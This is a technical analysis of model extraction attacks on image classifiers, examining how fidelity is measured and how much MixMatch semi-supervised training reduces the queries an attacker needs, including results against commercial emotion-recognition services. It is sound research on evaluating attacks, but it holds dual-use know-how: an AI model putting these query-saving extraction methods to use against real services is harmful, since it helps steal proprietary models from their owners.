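| Outcome | Fewest copied errors | An intermediate case | Most copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,329 | 9,204 | 9,152 |
| Only the victim right | 246 | 371 | 423 |
| Only the surrogate right | 0 | 125 | 177 |
| Both wrong, same class | 70 | 195 | 247 |
| Both wrong, different classes | 355 | 105 | 1 |
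| Share of the victim's errors copied | 16% | 46% | 58% |

An attacker doing reconnaissance would much prefer the last column to the first, because the surrogate there reproduces more than three times as many of the victim's mistakes. The published figures are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

In every column, at least 97% of the matches are photographs that both models classify correctly. Two good classifiers will agree on a clear photograph of a truck whether or not one was copied from the other. As both models become more accurate, fewer test images can show whether the surrogate has learned the victim's mistakes.

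The published figures determine the number of the victim's errors that the surrogate copies minus the number it corrects, but not either number on its own. This difference always equals fidelity minus the surrogate's accuracy, which here is 0.70 points, or 70 photographs. The three columns all have this difference, as $70 - 0$, $195 - 125$ and $247 - 177$. When fidelity is higher than the surrogate's accuracy, the surrogate therefore copies more of the victim's errors than it corrects.

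### Sampling error and variation between runs

Another 10,000 photographs would give a slightly different fidelity. If the test images are a random sample, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.24 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.47 points either way. An attack that takes 4,000 of the test images as queries leaves 6,000 for testing, and the standard error rises to 0.31 points. The share of errors copied is much less certain, because only the victim's 425 errors provide evidence about it. Its standard error is about 2 points.

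Testing two surrogates on the same photographs makes them easier to compare, because only photographs where exactly one surrogate matches the victim affect the difference in fidelity. Suppose that, in a test set of 10,000 photographs, surrogate A alone matches the victim on 250 and surrogate B alone on 200. The difference in fidelity is 0.5 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{450}/10{,}000$, or 0.21 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate test sets would give a standard error of 0.34 points, and the difference would look much more like chance. Researchers can do this calculation only if they keep the individual answers as well as the totals.

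The standard error applies to one trained surrogate. It does not cover the variation between surrogates trained with different random starting parameters, batch orders or queried images. With few labels, that variation can be the larger source of uncertainty. The spread in Berthelot and colleagues' accuracy was 0.87 points with 250 labels, where the standard error from the test images was about 0.31 points. With 4,000 labels, the spread was 0.06 points and the standard error about 0.24.

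Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar pattern in ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10. The spread in accuracy was 0.46 points when the network trained on 2% of the data and 0.15 points when it trained on all of it. Fidelity could vary more or less than accuracy, so a paper on extraction should report the spread in fidelity itself.

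Averaging over five runs reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. Jagielski and colleagues ran five trials of each attack. They report that the variance was slightly higher for MixMatch than for conventional training and much smaller than the gap between the two methods, but their table of results gives no spreads. All five trials copied the same victim, so they do not show how much fidelity would change if the victim were retrained from scratch.

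### Correcting for accuracy

Several measures try to remove the agreement that accuracy alone produces. The simplest rescales fidelity to the range that the accuracies allow. In the example, 93.99% lies 58% of the way from 89.04% to 97.54%. This rescaled fidelity equals the largest share of the victim's errors that the surrogate could have copied, as it does whenever the victim is the more accurate model.

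Other measures ask how much two models would agree if their errors were unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, notes that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of images. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, subtracts this chance level. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $a_v$ and $a_s$ are their accuracies,

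$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_v a_s + (1-a_v)(1-a_s), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models' errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means the models misclassify exactly the same images.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. In the extraction example, this reverses the ranking. Error consistency is 0.76 in the column with the fewest copied errors, 0.52 in the intermediate one and 0.42 in the column with the most. The first surrogate scores higher because it fails on every photograph the victim fails on, even though it usually gives a different wrong answer.

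Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure that requires the same answer, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). They designed it for language models answering multiple-choice questions, and it normally uses the probabilities that both models give to each option, but it also works with hard labels. If we treat the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the options, the observed agreement is simply the fidelity. Independent models would agree on

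$$0.9575 \times 0.9329 + \frac{0.0425 \times 0.0671}{9} \approx 0.8936$$

of the images, where the 9 assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. CAPA is then $(0.9399 - 0.8936)/(1 - 0.8936) \approx 0.44$. It is the same in all three columns, because it uses only the accuracies and the fidelity. It corrects for accuracy but still can't show how many errors the surrogate copied.

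*Cohen's kappa*, an older statistic for agreement between human raters, corrects only for how often each model predicts each class. If both models predict all ten classes equally often, chance agreement is 10% and kappa is about 0.93. That figure still includes almost all the agreement due to the models' accuracy. Different chance corrections give very different numbers for the same pair of models, so a paper that reports a "chance-corrected" fidelity must specify which correction it uses.

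Two networks trained separately on similar data will usually agree more often than the independence formula predicts, because some photographs are hard for any classifier and most classifiers are more likely to mistake a dog for a cat than for a truck. A positive score therefore does not prove that one network is a copy of the other.

### Looking only at the errors

The most direct evidence of copied mistakes is how often the surrogate gives the same wrong answer on photographs that the victim gets wrong. This share is 16%, 46% and 58% in the three columns. Measuring it requires true labels but no further queries if the researcher has stored the victim's test answers. The measure does not count errors that the surrogate makes on photographs the victim gets right.

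*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes a narrower measure, *misclassification agreement*. This is how often two models predict the same wrong class on images they both get wrong, corrected for the agreement expected if their answers on those images were independent. In the intermediate case, both models are wrong on 300 photographs and give the same answer on 195, or 65%. If chance agreement were 15%, the score would be $(0.65 - 0.15)/(1 - 0.15) \approx 0.59$.

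This measure shows whether the two models confuse the same classes, which is hard to see from plain fidelity because it mostly reflects agreement on correct answers. It ignores the 125 errors that the surrogate corrected, so a surrogate that shares very few errors with the victim could still score 1. The measure is easiest to interpret alongside the full set of counts.

### Confidence, altered images and transfer

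Fidelity compares only the top class of each model's prediction. In a two-class example from Goel and colleagues, the predictions $(0.49, 0.51)$ and $(0.51, 0.49)$ count as a disagreement although they are almost identical, while $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.51, 0.49)$ count as agreement although the first is nearly certain and the second is close to an even split. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.48 for the second.

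Stanton and colleagues report a distance of this type alongside top-class agreement. They use the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{C} f(x_j)_i \,\ln\frac{f(x_j)_i}{s_\theta(x_j)_i}$$

The KL divergence is 0 only if the two models give identical probabilities on every test image, and it grows quickly if the surrogate gives almost no probability to a class to which the victim gives a high probability. It also depends on the order of the models. For the nearly certain model and the guessing model above, it is about 0.62 in one direction and 1.57 in the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two, so the order doesn't matter.

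A probability distance shows whether the surrogate is uncertain on the same inputs as the victim. Jagielski and colleagues mention membership inference as a use for this, since that attack depends on the victim's confidence. Computing the distance requires soft labels from the victim, which an interface that returns only class names doesn't provide. Like fidelity, the distance tends to improve simply because both models become more accurate.

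A researcher can also apply the same fidelity formula to modified images, such as those with added noise, blur or alterations designed to cause errors. These images reveal differences between the two models' class boundaries that ordinary photographs rarely reveal. Adversarial fidelity is fidelity measured on images altered to cause errors. It depends on the size of the alterations and on which model they were designed to fool, so a paper should state both.

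*Transferability* is the share of photographs altered to fool the surrogate that also fool the victim. It is closer to what an attacker doing reconnaissance wants to know. Unlike adversarial fidelity, it doesn't require the two models to give the same wrong class. If an altered photograph of a dog makes the surrogate predict "cat" and the victim predict "truck", the attack has transferred even though the models disagree.

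Oliynyk and colleagues found no agreed way to measure transferability. In the 12 papers they compared, the maximum change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger changes generally transfer more easily. The size of the change may affect the score more than the extraction method does, so scores from different papers are not comparable. The same change can also fool two networks trained separately, so transferability, like fidelity, needs a baseline.

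### Baselines and reporting

The most useful baseline is a model trained on the same images and with the same method as the surrogate, but with true labels instead of the victim's answers. The researcher measures how often this model agrees with the victim. To study distillation, Lanzillotta and colleagues similarly trained one student on the teacher's outputs and an otherwise identical one on true labels. Both models' accuracies still matter, because better labels can raise fidelity without any copying of errors. In the Lanzillotta study, for example, the distilled student was 6.0 points more accurate than the other student when both were trained on 10% of the CIFAR-10 data.

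Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet results include this baseline. They measured a looser form of fidelity, based on the top five classes, for their larger network:

| Training images | Labels from | Top-five accuracy | Top-five fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of ImageNet | ImageNet | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | Victim | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| All of ImageNet | ImageNet | 93.70% | 95.11% |
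| All of ImageNet | Victim | 94.26% | 96.24% |

A network that had learned nothing from the victim reached 95.11% fidelity, so the surrogate's 96.24% is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. With a tenth of the images, the victim's labels raised fidelity by 1.40 points and accuracy by 1.31, so greater accuracy could explain most of the gain in fidelity. With all the images, fidelity rose by 1.13 points and accuracy by only 0.56, which suggests that the surrogate also learned some of the victim's particular behaviour.

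The table of MixMatch results does not include a baseline MixMatch network trained on true labels. Such a network might have agreed with the victim nearly as often as the surrogate did, because the victim's answers in those experiments were probably almost the same as the true labels.

Stanton and colleagues use another control, which also works when the victim's answers are better training labels than the true ones. They train a second teacher independently, distil a second student from it the same way, and measure how often that student agrees with the first teacher. For extraction, the researcher would train a second victim and run the same attack on it. If the second surrogate agrees with the first victim as often as the first surrogate does, the agreement comes from both being good classifiers, not from copying that victim. The researcher can also compare the two victims directly, which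 shows how often two models trained on the same data agree when neither is a copy.

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found that none of the three usual measures (accuracy, fidelity and transferability) appears in all of them. Accuracy was the most common, although it is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the victim's accuracy, and fidelity was often missing. They recommend reporting accuracy and fidelity on the same test data. They also recommend comparing attacks only if the attackers have the same level of knowledge about the victim's data, architecture and outputs. The largest group of papers that meets this condition has at most 11 members.

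A paper that reports fidelity could add the five counts from the table of outcomes with almost no extra work, since the researcher already has both models' answers and the true labels. Readers could use those counts to calculate each model's accuracy, the fidelity, the error consistency and the share of errors copied. If the paper also reported the spread between runs and how often an independently trained model agrees with the victim, readers could judge how much of the fidelity came from the victim's answers.

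## How many queries MixMatch saves

Oliynyk and colleagues note that the number of queries is a common measure of an extraction attack's efficiency. The main evidence that MixMatch reduces this number is an experiment published by Jagielski and colleagues in 2019, in which MixMatch with 250 queries produced a better copy than ordinary training with 4,000. Liang, Pang and colleagues tried the method on commercial services and found much smaller savings (*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, 2023).

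### The experiment on SVHN and CIFAR-10

Jagielski and colleagues trained one victim on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, and another on CIFAR-10. Both were 28-layer convolutional networks called WideResNet-28-2. The SVHN victim learned from 73,257 labelled images and classified 97.36% of the 26,032 test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 victim learned from 50,000 images and classified 95.75% of its test images correctly.

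The attacker had the victim's own training images without their labels. With 250 queries, this left 73,007 unlabelled images for SVHN and 49,750 for CIFAR-10. Jagielski and colleagues ran five trials of MixMatch and five of ordinary supervised training, which used only the queried images. They took the median of each run's last 20 checkpoints, as Berthelot and colleagues had done. These were the surrogates' accuracy and fidelity:

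| Victim and training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, supervised | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

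On CIFAR-10 with 250 queries, MixMatch raised fidelity by 35.2 percentage points. The supervised surrogate disagreed with the victim on about 4,640 of the 10,000 test images, and the MixMatch surrogate on about 1,120. The gain fell to 17.4 points with 1,000 queries and 6.6 with 4,000. With the same numbers of queries on SVHN, the gains were 16.9, 7.6 and 2.9 points.

Accuracy and fidelity rose by nearly the same amount in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with 250 queries, accuracy rose by 34.6 points. MixMatch therefore seems to have increased agreement with the victim mainly by making the surrogate more accurate.

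Additional queries improve the surrogate much less with MixMatch than with supervised training. Increasing the number of queries from 250 to 4,000 raised fidelity by 1.2 points on SVHN and 5.2 on CIFAR-10 with MixMatch, compared with 15.2 and 33.8 points with supervised training. With 4,000 queries, the MixMatch surrogate's accuracy was 0.29 points below the victim's on SVHN and 2.46 below on CIFAR-10.

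### What "16 times" compares

Jagielski and colleagues describe their learning attacks as 16 times more query-efficient than existing techniques. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches a comparison in the caption of their results table, where MixMatch with 250 queries beat supervised training with 4,000 on both datasets. The accuracies were 87.98% and 86.51% on CIFAR-10, and 95.82% and 94.25% on SVHN.

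The factor of 16 is therefore the ratio of the largest query budget in the experiment, 4,000, to the smallest, 250. It understates the saving at 250 queries, because MixMatch with 250 queries did better than supervised training with 4,000. At larger budgets, the saving may be less than a factor of 16.

We can estimate it for CIFAR-10 from the supervised error rates. With 4,000 answers the supervised surrogate had an error of 13.49%, and the victim, which had all 50,000 true labels, had an error of 4.25%. Suppose that a supervised surrogate with 50,000 answers would do as well as the victim, and that the error falls as a power of the number of labels $m$ between those two points:

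$$E(m) = 13.49\% \times \left(\frac{m}{4{,}000}\right)^{-0.457}$$

Solving for $m$ gives the number of queries that supervised training would need to match each MixMatch surrogate:

| Queries with MixMatch | Accuracy | Estimated supervised queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.98% | 5,100 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 90.63% | 8,900 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 93.29% | 18,400 | 5 |

These rough estimates suggest that the ratio falls quickly as the attacker seeks more accuracy, but the absolute saving grows. At ten cents an answer, MixMatch saves the attacker in the running example about 490 dollars at the lowest accuracy in the table and about 1,440 dollars at the highest. The same calculation for SVHN gives ratios of about 53, 39 and 12. These are higher because supervised training improves slowly on SVHN beyond 4,000 labels, while MixMatch is already close to the victim's accuracy with 250.

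The baseline is supervised training on the queried images alone. Jagielski and colleagues did not include an active-learning attack in the table, so the figure of 16 doesn't compare MixMatch with the best extraction method of the time.

Berthelot and colleagues similarly claimed that MixMatch needed only one sixteenth as many labels in ordinary training with true labels. They also compared 250 labels with 4,000, but their test was harder because the baseline, Mean Teacher, could learn from the rest of the training images without labels, as MixMatch did. MixMatch had an error of 11.08% with 250 labels, and Mean Teacher had 10.36% with 4,000.

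Neither ratio counts the work of collecting the unlabelled images. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Jagielski and colleagues list the need for a large unlabelled dataset next to the method's advantages. An attacker who already has 50,000 suitable photographs gets the full saving, but one who has to gather them may spend less by making more queries instead.

### What the victim's mistakes cost

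Comparing the surrogate's accuracy with that of MixMatch trained on true labels gives an idea of how much the victim's wrong answers matter. The true-label results come from Berthelot and colleagues, with the spread over five sets of labelled images:

| Dataset and source of labels | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, victim | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| SVHN, true labels | 96.22% ± 0.26 | 96.73% ± 0.31 | 97.11% ± 0.06 |
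| CIFAR-10, victim | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 88.92% ± 0.87 | 92.25% ± 0.32 | 93.76% ± 0.06 |

On SVHN the differences were at most 0.4 points, and the surrogate trained on the victim's answers was slightly ahead with 1,000 labels. On CIFAR-10 that surrogate was behind by 0.9, 1.6 and 0.5 points.

The 1.6-point gap is well outside the spread of the true-label runs, but the victim's wrong answers are an unlikely cause. The share of wrong answers should be about the same at every budget, yet the gap shrinks to 0.5 points with 4,000 labels. Qing Yu's unofficial version of MixMatch reached 90.52% with 1,000 true labels, close to the surrogate's 90.63%. Most of the gap could therefore come from chance or from differences in code or in the choice of labelled images.

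The victim probably made few errors here, since the queries came from its own training set. An attacker with new photographs would receive more wrong answers, and this comparison doesn't show how much those would matter.

### MixMatch against commercial services

Liang and colleagues built an open-source platform, MEBench, to test whether extraction attacks work as well on real services as on victim models that researchers train themselves. They used it on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Face++. They tried MixMatch on the Microsoft and Amazon services that identify the emotion shown in a photograph of a face.

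The photographs came from three public research datasets, RAFDB, EXPW and FER+. Liang and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for the attack and kept 20% for testing. Both services returned a confidence score for every emotion. The query budgets ran from 4 to 128 batches of 64 photographs, or from 256 to 8,192 queries. The surrogate's fidelity was, with ordinary training first and MixMatch second:

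| Queries | Microsoft, RAFDB | Microsoft, EXPW | Amazon, FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 68.94% → 70.25% | 70.25% → 72.41% | 41.41% → 49.73% |
| 512 | 73.80% → 75.01% | 73.42% → 74.88% | 48.09% → 55.39% |
| 1,024 | 77.36% → 78.67% | 76.98% → 77.65% | 53.84% → 59.20% |
| 2,048 | 79.43% → 80.62% | 78.45% → 80.05% | 59.66% → 62.32% |
| 4,096 | 81.42% → 82.47% | 80.17% → 81.60% | – |
| 8,192 | 83.29% → 83.93% | 81.54% → 82.85% | – |
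| Average gain | 1.12 points | 1.44 points | 5.91 points |

MixMatch improved fidelity in all 16 comparisons, although some of the gains against Microsoft were no larger than the variation between runs. Against Amazon, the gain was 8.3 points with 256 queries and 2.7 with 2,048. However, on images altered to cause errors, the Amazon surrogate agreed with the service slightly less often when trained with MixMatch than without it.

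We can convert these gains into queries by interpolating between neighbouring budgets on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary training would have needed 1.2 to 2.1 times as many queries to match MixMatch against Microsoft, and 1.4 to 2.4 times as many against Amazon. These savings are useful but far below a factor of 16.

Active learning did worse in the same study. Choosing queries with the greedy k-centre rule changed fidelity by between −1.4 and +0.8 points, and most changes were negative. Liang and colleagues recommend against using it on real services.

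The gains may have been small partly because there was limited room for improvement. Even with all of the roughly 12,200 RAFDB attack photographs labelled, ordinary training reached a fidelity of only 84.35% against Microsoft. The surrogate with 256 queries was 15.4 points below that, and MixMatch closed 1.3 points of the gap, or 9%. It closed 16% of the gap for EXPW and 38% for Amazon. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Jagielski and colleagues, MixMatch closed 76% of the gap between the supervised surrogate and perfect agreement, so limited room for improvement explains only part of the difference.

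Nobody can repeat the Microsoft half of the study on the same service anymore, because Microsoft has withdrawn its emotion recognition to prevent misuse.

### The disagreement on CIFAR-10

Liang and colleagues also ran MixMatch on a CIFAR-10 victim they had trained themselves, to check that their setup worked. This allows a more direct comparison with the earlier experiment. The table gives fidelity in both studies:

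| Queries | Liang, ordinary | Liang, MixMatch | Jagielski, supervised | Jagielski, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or 256 | 35.05% | 49.35% | 53.61% | 88.79% |
| 512 | 50.41% | 58.68% | – | – |
| 1,000 or 1,024 | 49.46% | 79.21% | 73.96% | 91.39% |
| 2,048 | 71.98% | 79.22% | – | – |
| 4,000 or 4,096 | 73.92% | 83.23% | 87.37% | 93.99% |
| All | 92.88% | 92.00% | – | – |

When the victim had labelled every image, MixMatch was 0.88 points behind ordinary training. This is unsurprising, because MixMatch had no unlabelled images left to learn from.

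At the smallest budget, the two MixMatch results differ by 39.4 points. The two supervised results, which did not use MixMatch, differ by 18.6 points, so almost half of the gap comes from something that affected both kinds of training. The rest comes from how much MixMatch helped, which was 14.3 points for Liang and colleagues and 35.2 for Jagielski and colleagues.

At larger query budgets, MixMatch helped more in the later study than in the earlier one. With 1,024 queries it added 29.8 points, up from 17.4, and with 4,096 it added 9.3, up from 6.6. Liang and colleagues conclude from their results on commercial services that MixMatch helps less than the earlier paper reported, but their CIFAR-10 results support that only at the smallest budget.

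Those figures are also noisy. Liang and colleagues don't report their spread, and three of their tables give different fidelities for ordinary training with 512 queries: 50.41%, 47.85% and 33.94%. In the table above, ordinary training did slightly worse with 1,024 queries than with 512, and MixMatch gained almost nothing between 1,024 and 2,048. This much variation makes the individual gains unreliable, but it is too small to explain a gap of 39 points.

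### Which supervised result is unusual

Other studies suggest that Jagielski and colleagues' supervised surrogate was unusually good. Liang and colleagues cite InverseNet, a 2021 attack, as reaching 45% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries and 70% with 5,000. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied three CIFAR-10 victims that returned only hard labels. A small convolutional network trained from scratch reached 48% to 51% fidelity with 1,000 queries and 71% to 74% with 5,000.

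Liang and colleagues' results with ordinary training fit this pattern, reaching 49% with 1,024 queries and 74% with 4,096. Jagielski and colleagues' result is an exception, at 73.96% with 1,000 queries, apparently because their network or training procedure learned well from few labels even without MixMatch. This makes their 16-fold saving in queries more impressive, since a weaker baseline would have made the saving look larger.

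Independent experiments also support their MixMatch results. Sanyal and colleagues' surrogate reached 92.00% accuracy with 4,000 queries, close to the 93.29% in the original experiment. The closest check for 250 queries is Yu's run, which reached 88.71% with 250 true labels. Yu did not use a victim, but a victim's labels would have been almost the same. The 49.35% result therefore probably reflects the later study's setup rather than a general weakness of MixMatch.

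### What the two papers document

Liang and colleagues suggest that the models and data explain the difference from the earlier results. They mistakenly write that Jagielski and colleagues tested a one-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, and they contrast this with the much more complex models that commercial services use. The CIFAR-10 victim in the MixMatch experiment was the 28-layer WideResNet. The earlier paper studied fully connected networks with one hidden layer, but for a different attack that calculates the victim's weights directly.

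The two papers leave out many of the details that would settle the matter:

| | Jagielski and colleagues | Liang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pool | All unqueried training images, 49,750 with 250 queries | Size not given |
| Victim | WideResNet-28-2, 95.75% accuracy | Not given |
| Surrogate | Not given | Not given |
| Training length | Not given | Not given |
| Augmentation | As part of MixMatch, without details | Not given |
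| Trials | Five | Not given |

Any explanation is therefore partly conjecture. The size of the unlabelled pool is a strong candidate for the weak result at 256 queries. Liang and colleagues write that they paired each labelled batch with an unlabelled batch of equal size. This may only describe how MixMatch fills its batches, but it could also mean that the whole pool was only as large as the query budget. The surrogate would then have had 256 unlabelled images instead of 49,750. However, a small pool can't explain the gap between the supervised runs, because those runs used no unlabelled images.

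The surrogate's architecture could have affected both kinds of training. In their other face experiments, Liang and colleagues often used ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, while Berthelot and colleagues' main network has 1.5 million. A standard ResNet-50 also reduces an image's width and height by a factor of 32, so a CIFAR-10 photograph would shrink to a single point before the final layer. If Liang and colleagues used this network unadapted, it would have lost much of the photographs' detail. The number of parameters alone is a less convincing explanation, because on larger photographs of faces they found that fidelity differed by less than 0.6 points between ResNets of different depths and widths.

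A shorter schedule could also have hurt both kinds of training. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. If an epoch meant one pass through four labelled batches, that would be only 800 steps, compared with about a million in a full MixMatch run.

Augmentation probably explains less of the gap. When Liang and colleagues added random cropping and resizing to ordinary training in attacks on the commercial services, fidelity changed by between −1.2 and +4.1 points. Augmentation might matter more with 256 labels, or in MixMatch, which also needs it to guess labels. But an effect of a few points would leave most of the gap unexplained.

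Unlike in the CIFAR-10 check, the attacker's photographs were not known to be the services' training data, and Amazon's service used eight emotion categories while the datasets have seven. Photographs of faces may also group by person, pose or lighting more than by emotion. The boundaries between emotions would then run through dense regions of the data, whereas MixMatch relies on them running through sparse ones. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

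Pool size can't fully explain the results for the services either. FER+ gave the largest gain even though it was the smallest dataset, with about 3,200 photographs available for the attack. The service and the dataset changed together in that comparison, so we can't tell which was responsible. Separating these factors would require an experiment that varied only the pool and kept the victim and training procedure fixed.

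### Comparisons from 2025

Jagielski and colleagues and Liang and colleagues mostly used supervised training from scratch as the baseline for MixMatch. But an attacker can now download a network already trained on millions of photographs, and *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) assumes that an informed attacker will do this and then fine-tune the network on the victim's answers.

The results of Oliynyk and colleagues show how much pretraining helps. They took a ResNet-18 that had learned from ImageNet and fine-tuned it on hard labels for CIFAR-10 images, without any semi-supervised training. These were its fidelities across their three victims, next to the 2019 MixMatch results:

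| Queries | Pretrained ResNet-18, supervised | MixMatch (Jagielski) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | – | 88.79% |
| 1,000 | 81.3–82.7% | 91.39% |
| 4,000 | – | 93.99% |
| 5,000 | 87.4–88.9% | – |
| 10,000 | 90.0–92.3% | – |

With 1,000 queries, the pretrained network did far better than the small network trained from scratch, and about 8 points better than the supervised surrogate of Jagielski and colleagues. But it needed about 5,000 queries to reach the fidelity that MixMatch reached with 250, and about 10,000 to match MixMatch with 1,000. These ratios of 20 and 10 are only rough, because the victims, networks and types of answer differ between the studies, but they suggest that pretraining alone has not made semi-supervised extraction obsolete on this dataset.

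An attacker could also start MixMatch from a pretrained network. MixMatch might then save fewer queries, because a pretrained network already groups similar photographs together and has less to learn from the unlabelled pool. Neither study tested this combination.

The saving also seems to depend on where the unlabelled images come from. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2019 results left it unclear whether unlabelled images help when they come from a different source than the victim's data. They tested this with their own semi-supervised method, QueryWise, using 5,000 hard-label queries. With randomly chosen queries, QueryWise raised fidelity from 66.66% to 73.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.84% to 71.20% on SVHN, but lowered it by half a point on MNIST. QueryWise is a different method from MixMatch,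 so this is not a replication, but the gains of 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are closer to those on the commercial services than to the 35 points of the original experiment.

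## Why an accurate surrogate can still disagree with the victim

A surrogate trained with MixMatch can be clearly more accurate than its victim but still disagree with it on more than a fifth of ordinary test images. Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the victim is wrong. MixMatch tends to favour accuracy because the unlabelled images carry information about the true classes but none about the victim.

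### Mistakes that the pool removes

Suppose the attacker's 50,000 photographs include 1,000 curled-up dogs that look alike to the surrogate, and the victim labels 200 of them "cat". An attacker with 4,000 queries would get labels for about 80 of these dogs, roughly 64 "dog" and 16 "cat". To copy the victim, the surrogate would need a boundary that runs through the group and separates the dogs labelled "cat" from the rest. MixMatch discourages such a boundary, because the surrogate can match its sharpened guesses for the other 920 photographs more easily if the boundary stays outside the group. Most of the victim's labels for the group are also "dog", so the surrogate will probably label the whole group "dog", apart from a few queried photographs that it has memorised. It would then be right about almost all 1,000 photographs but agree with the victim on only about 800.

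The outcome changes if the victim's 200 mistakes are all dogs on the same kind of cushion and form a separate, dense group. The attacker would get about 16 answers for that group, all "cat", and MixMatch would spread this label to the other 184 photographs. We should therefore expect the surrogate to correct mistakes scattered among correctly classified images and to copy mistakes that fill a whole group.

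This prediction follows from how MixMatch works, but none of the studies discussed here tested it directly. Jagielski and colleagues attribute MixMatch's gains to a "prior" built from the unlabelled images, but they did not examine which of the victim's errors their surrogates repeated.

### Copying weak and strong victims

Sanyal and colleagues provide a partial test. Before attacking a service with many models, they copied one victim at a time with MixMatch and 4,000 queries. The deliberately undertrained victims were a MobileNetV3-small (small), a ResNet-101 (medium) and a DenseNet-161 (large). The surrogate was always a ResNet-50, which can exceed 95% on both datasets. These were the results:

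| Victim | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 67.29% | 64.63% | −2.66 points |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 88.98% | 78.48% | −10.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, large | 92.00% | 87.13% | −4.87 points |
| SVHN, small | 56.67% | 56.34% | −0.33 points |
| SVHN, medium | 91.46% | 76.75% | −14.71 points |
| SVHN, large | 95.66% | 92.40% | −3.26 points |

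The last column is the share of test images on which the surrogate copies an error by the victim, minus the share on which it corrects one. It is negative in every row, so each surrogate corrected more errors than it copied. In the MixMatch experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, this difference was always positive, between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points. The victims in those experiments were right on about 96% and 97% of the test images, so the surrogates had far fewer errors to correct.

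The medium CIFAR-10 victim was less than 80% accurate, although Sanyal and colleagues give its exact accuracy only in a plot. Its surrogate was at least about nine points more accurate, and the two disagreed on 2,152 of the 10,000 test images. For the medium SVHN victim, we can show the same thing from the table alone. The surrogate agreed with this victim on 76.75% of the images. If the victim had been more than 85.29% accurate, they would have had to agree on more, so the surrogate was at least 6.2 points more accurate than its victim.

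The figures also limit how many of its victim's errors the medium CIFAR-10 surrogate can have copied. If the victim was 78% accurate, it made 2,200 errors. The surrogate made 1,102, so it must have corrected at least 1,098 of the victim's errors, about half. It corrected 1,050 more of them than it copied, so it can have copied at most 575, or 26%. The victim's true accuracy may differ from 78%, but for any value that fits the results, the surrogate corrected at least 48% of the victim's errors and copied at most 34%.

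Better labels raised the surrogate's accuracy more than its fidelity, or agreement with the victim. When all the labels came from the medium CIFAR-10 victim instead of a mixture of that victim and weaker models, accuracy rose by 16.0 points and fidelity by 8.2. On SVHN, the same change raised accuracy by 14.3 points and fidelity by 8.5.

The unlabeled pool cannot correct every error in a victim's labels. For example, the surrogates of the small victims were right on only 67% and 57% of the test images, although the same network can exceed 95%. If a victim mislabels most of the queried images in a dense group, MixMatch will probably spread the wrong class through the group.

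These results fit the pool's expected effect, but they do not prove that the pool caused them. Sanyal and colleagues did not train a surrogate on the same answers without the unlabelled images. MixUp also helps a network ignore scattered wrong labels, even without an unlabelled pool. Because the queries came from the victim's training set, the surrogate may have received mostly correct labels and few examples of the mistakes it was supposed to reproduce. Training surrogates on identical answers with and without the pool, then counting the errors each copied, would separate these explanations.

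### Photographs between the groups

The surrogate and victim can also disagree in regions with few photographs. The pool does little to determine the boundary between cats and dogs there, so two surrogates could classify an unusual photograph differently and fit the rest of the data equally well.

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) studied such photographs while developing a method to detect extraction attacks. The researchers saved a classifier after each of 100 training epochs and recorded when its predicted class for each image stopped changing. They call an image easy if this happened early and hard if it happened late. The measure does not use the true label.

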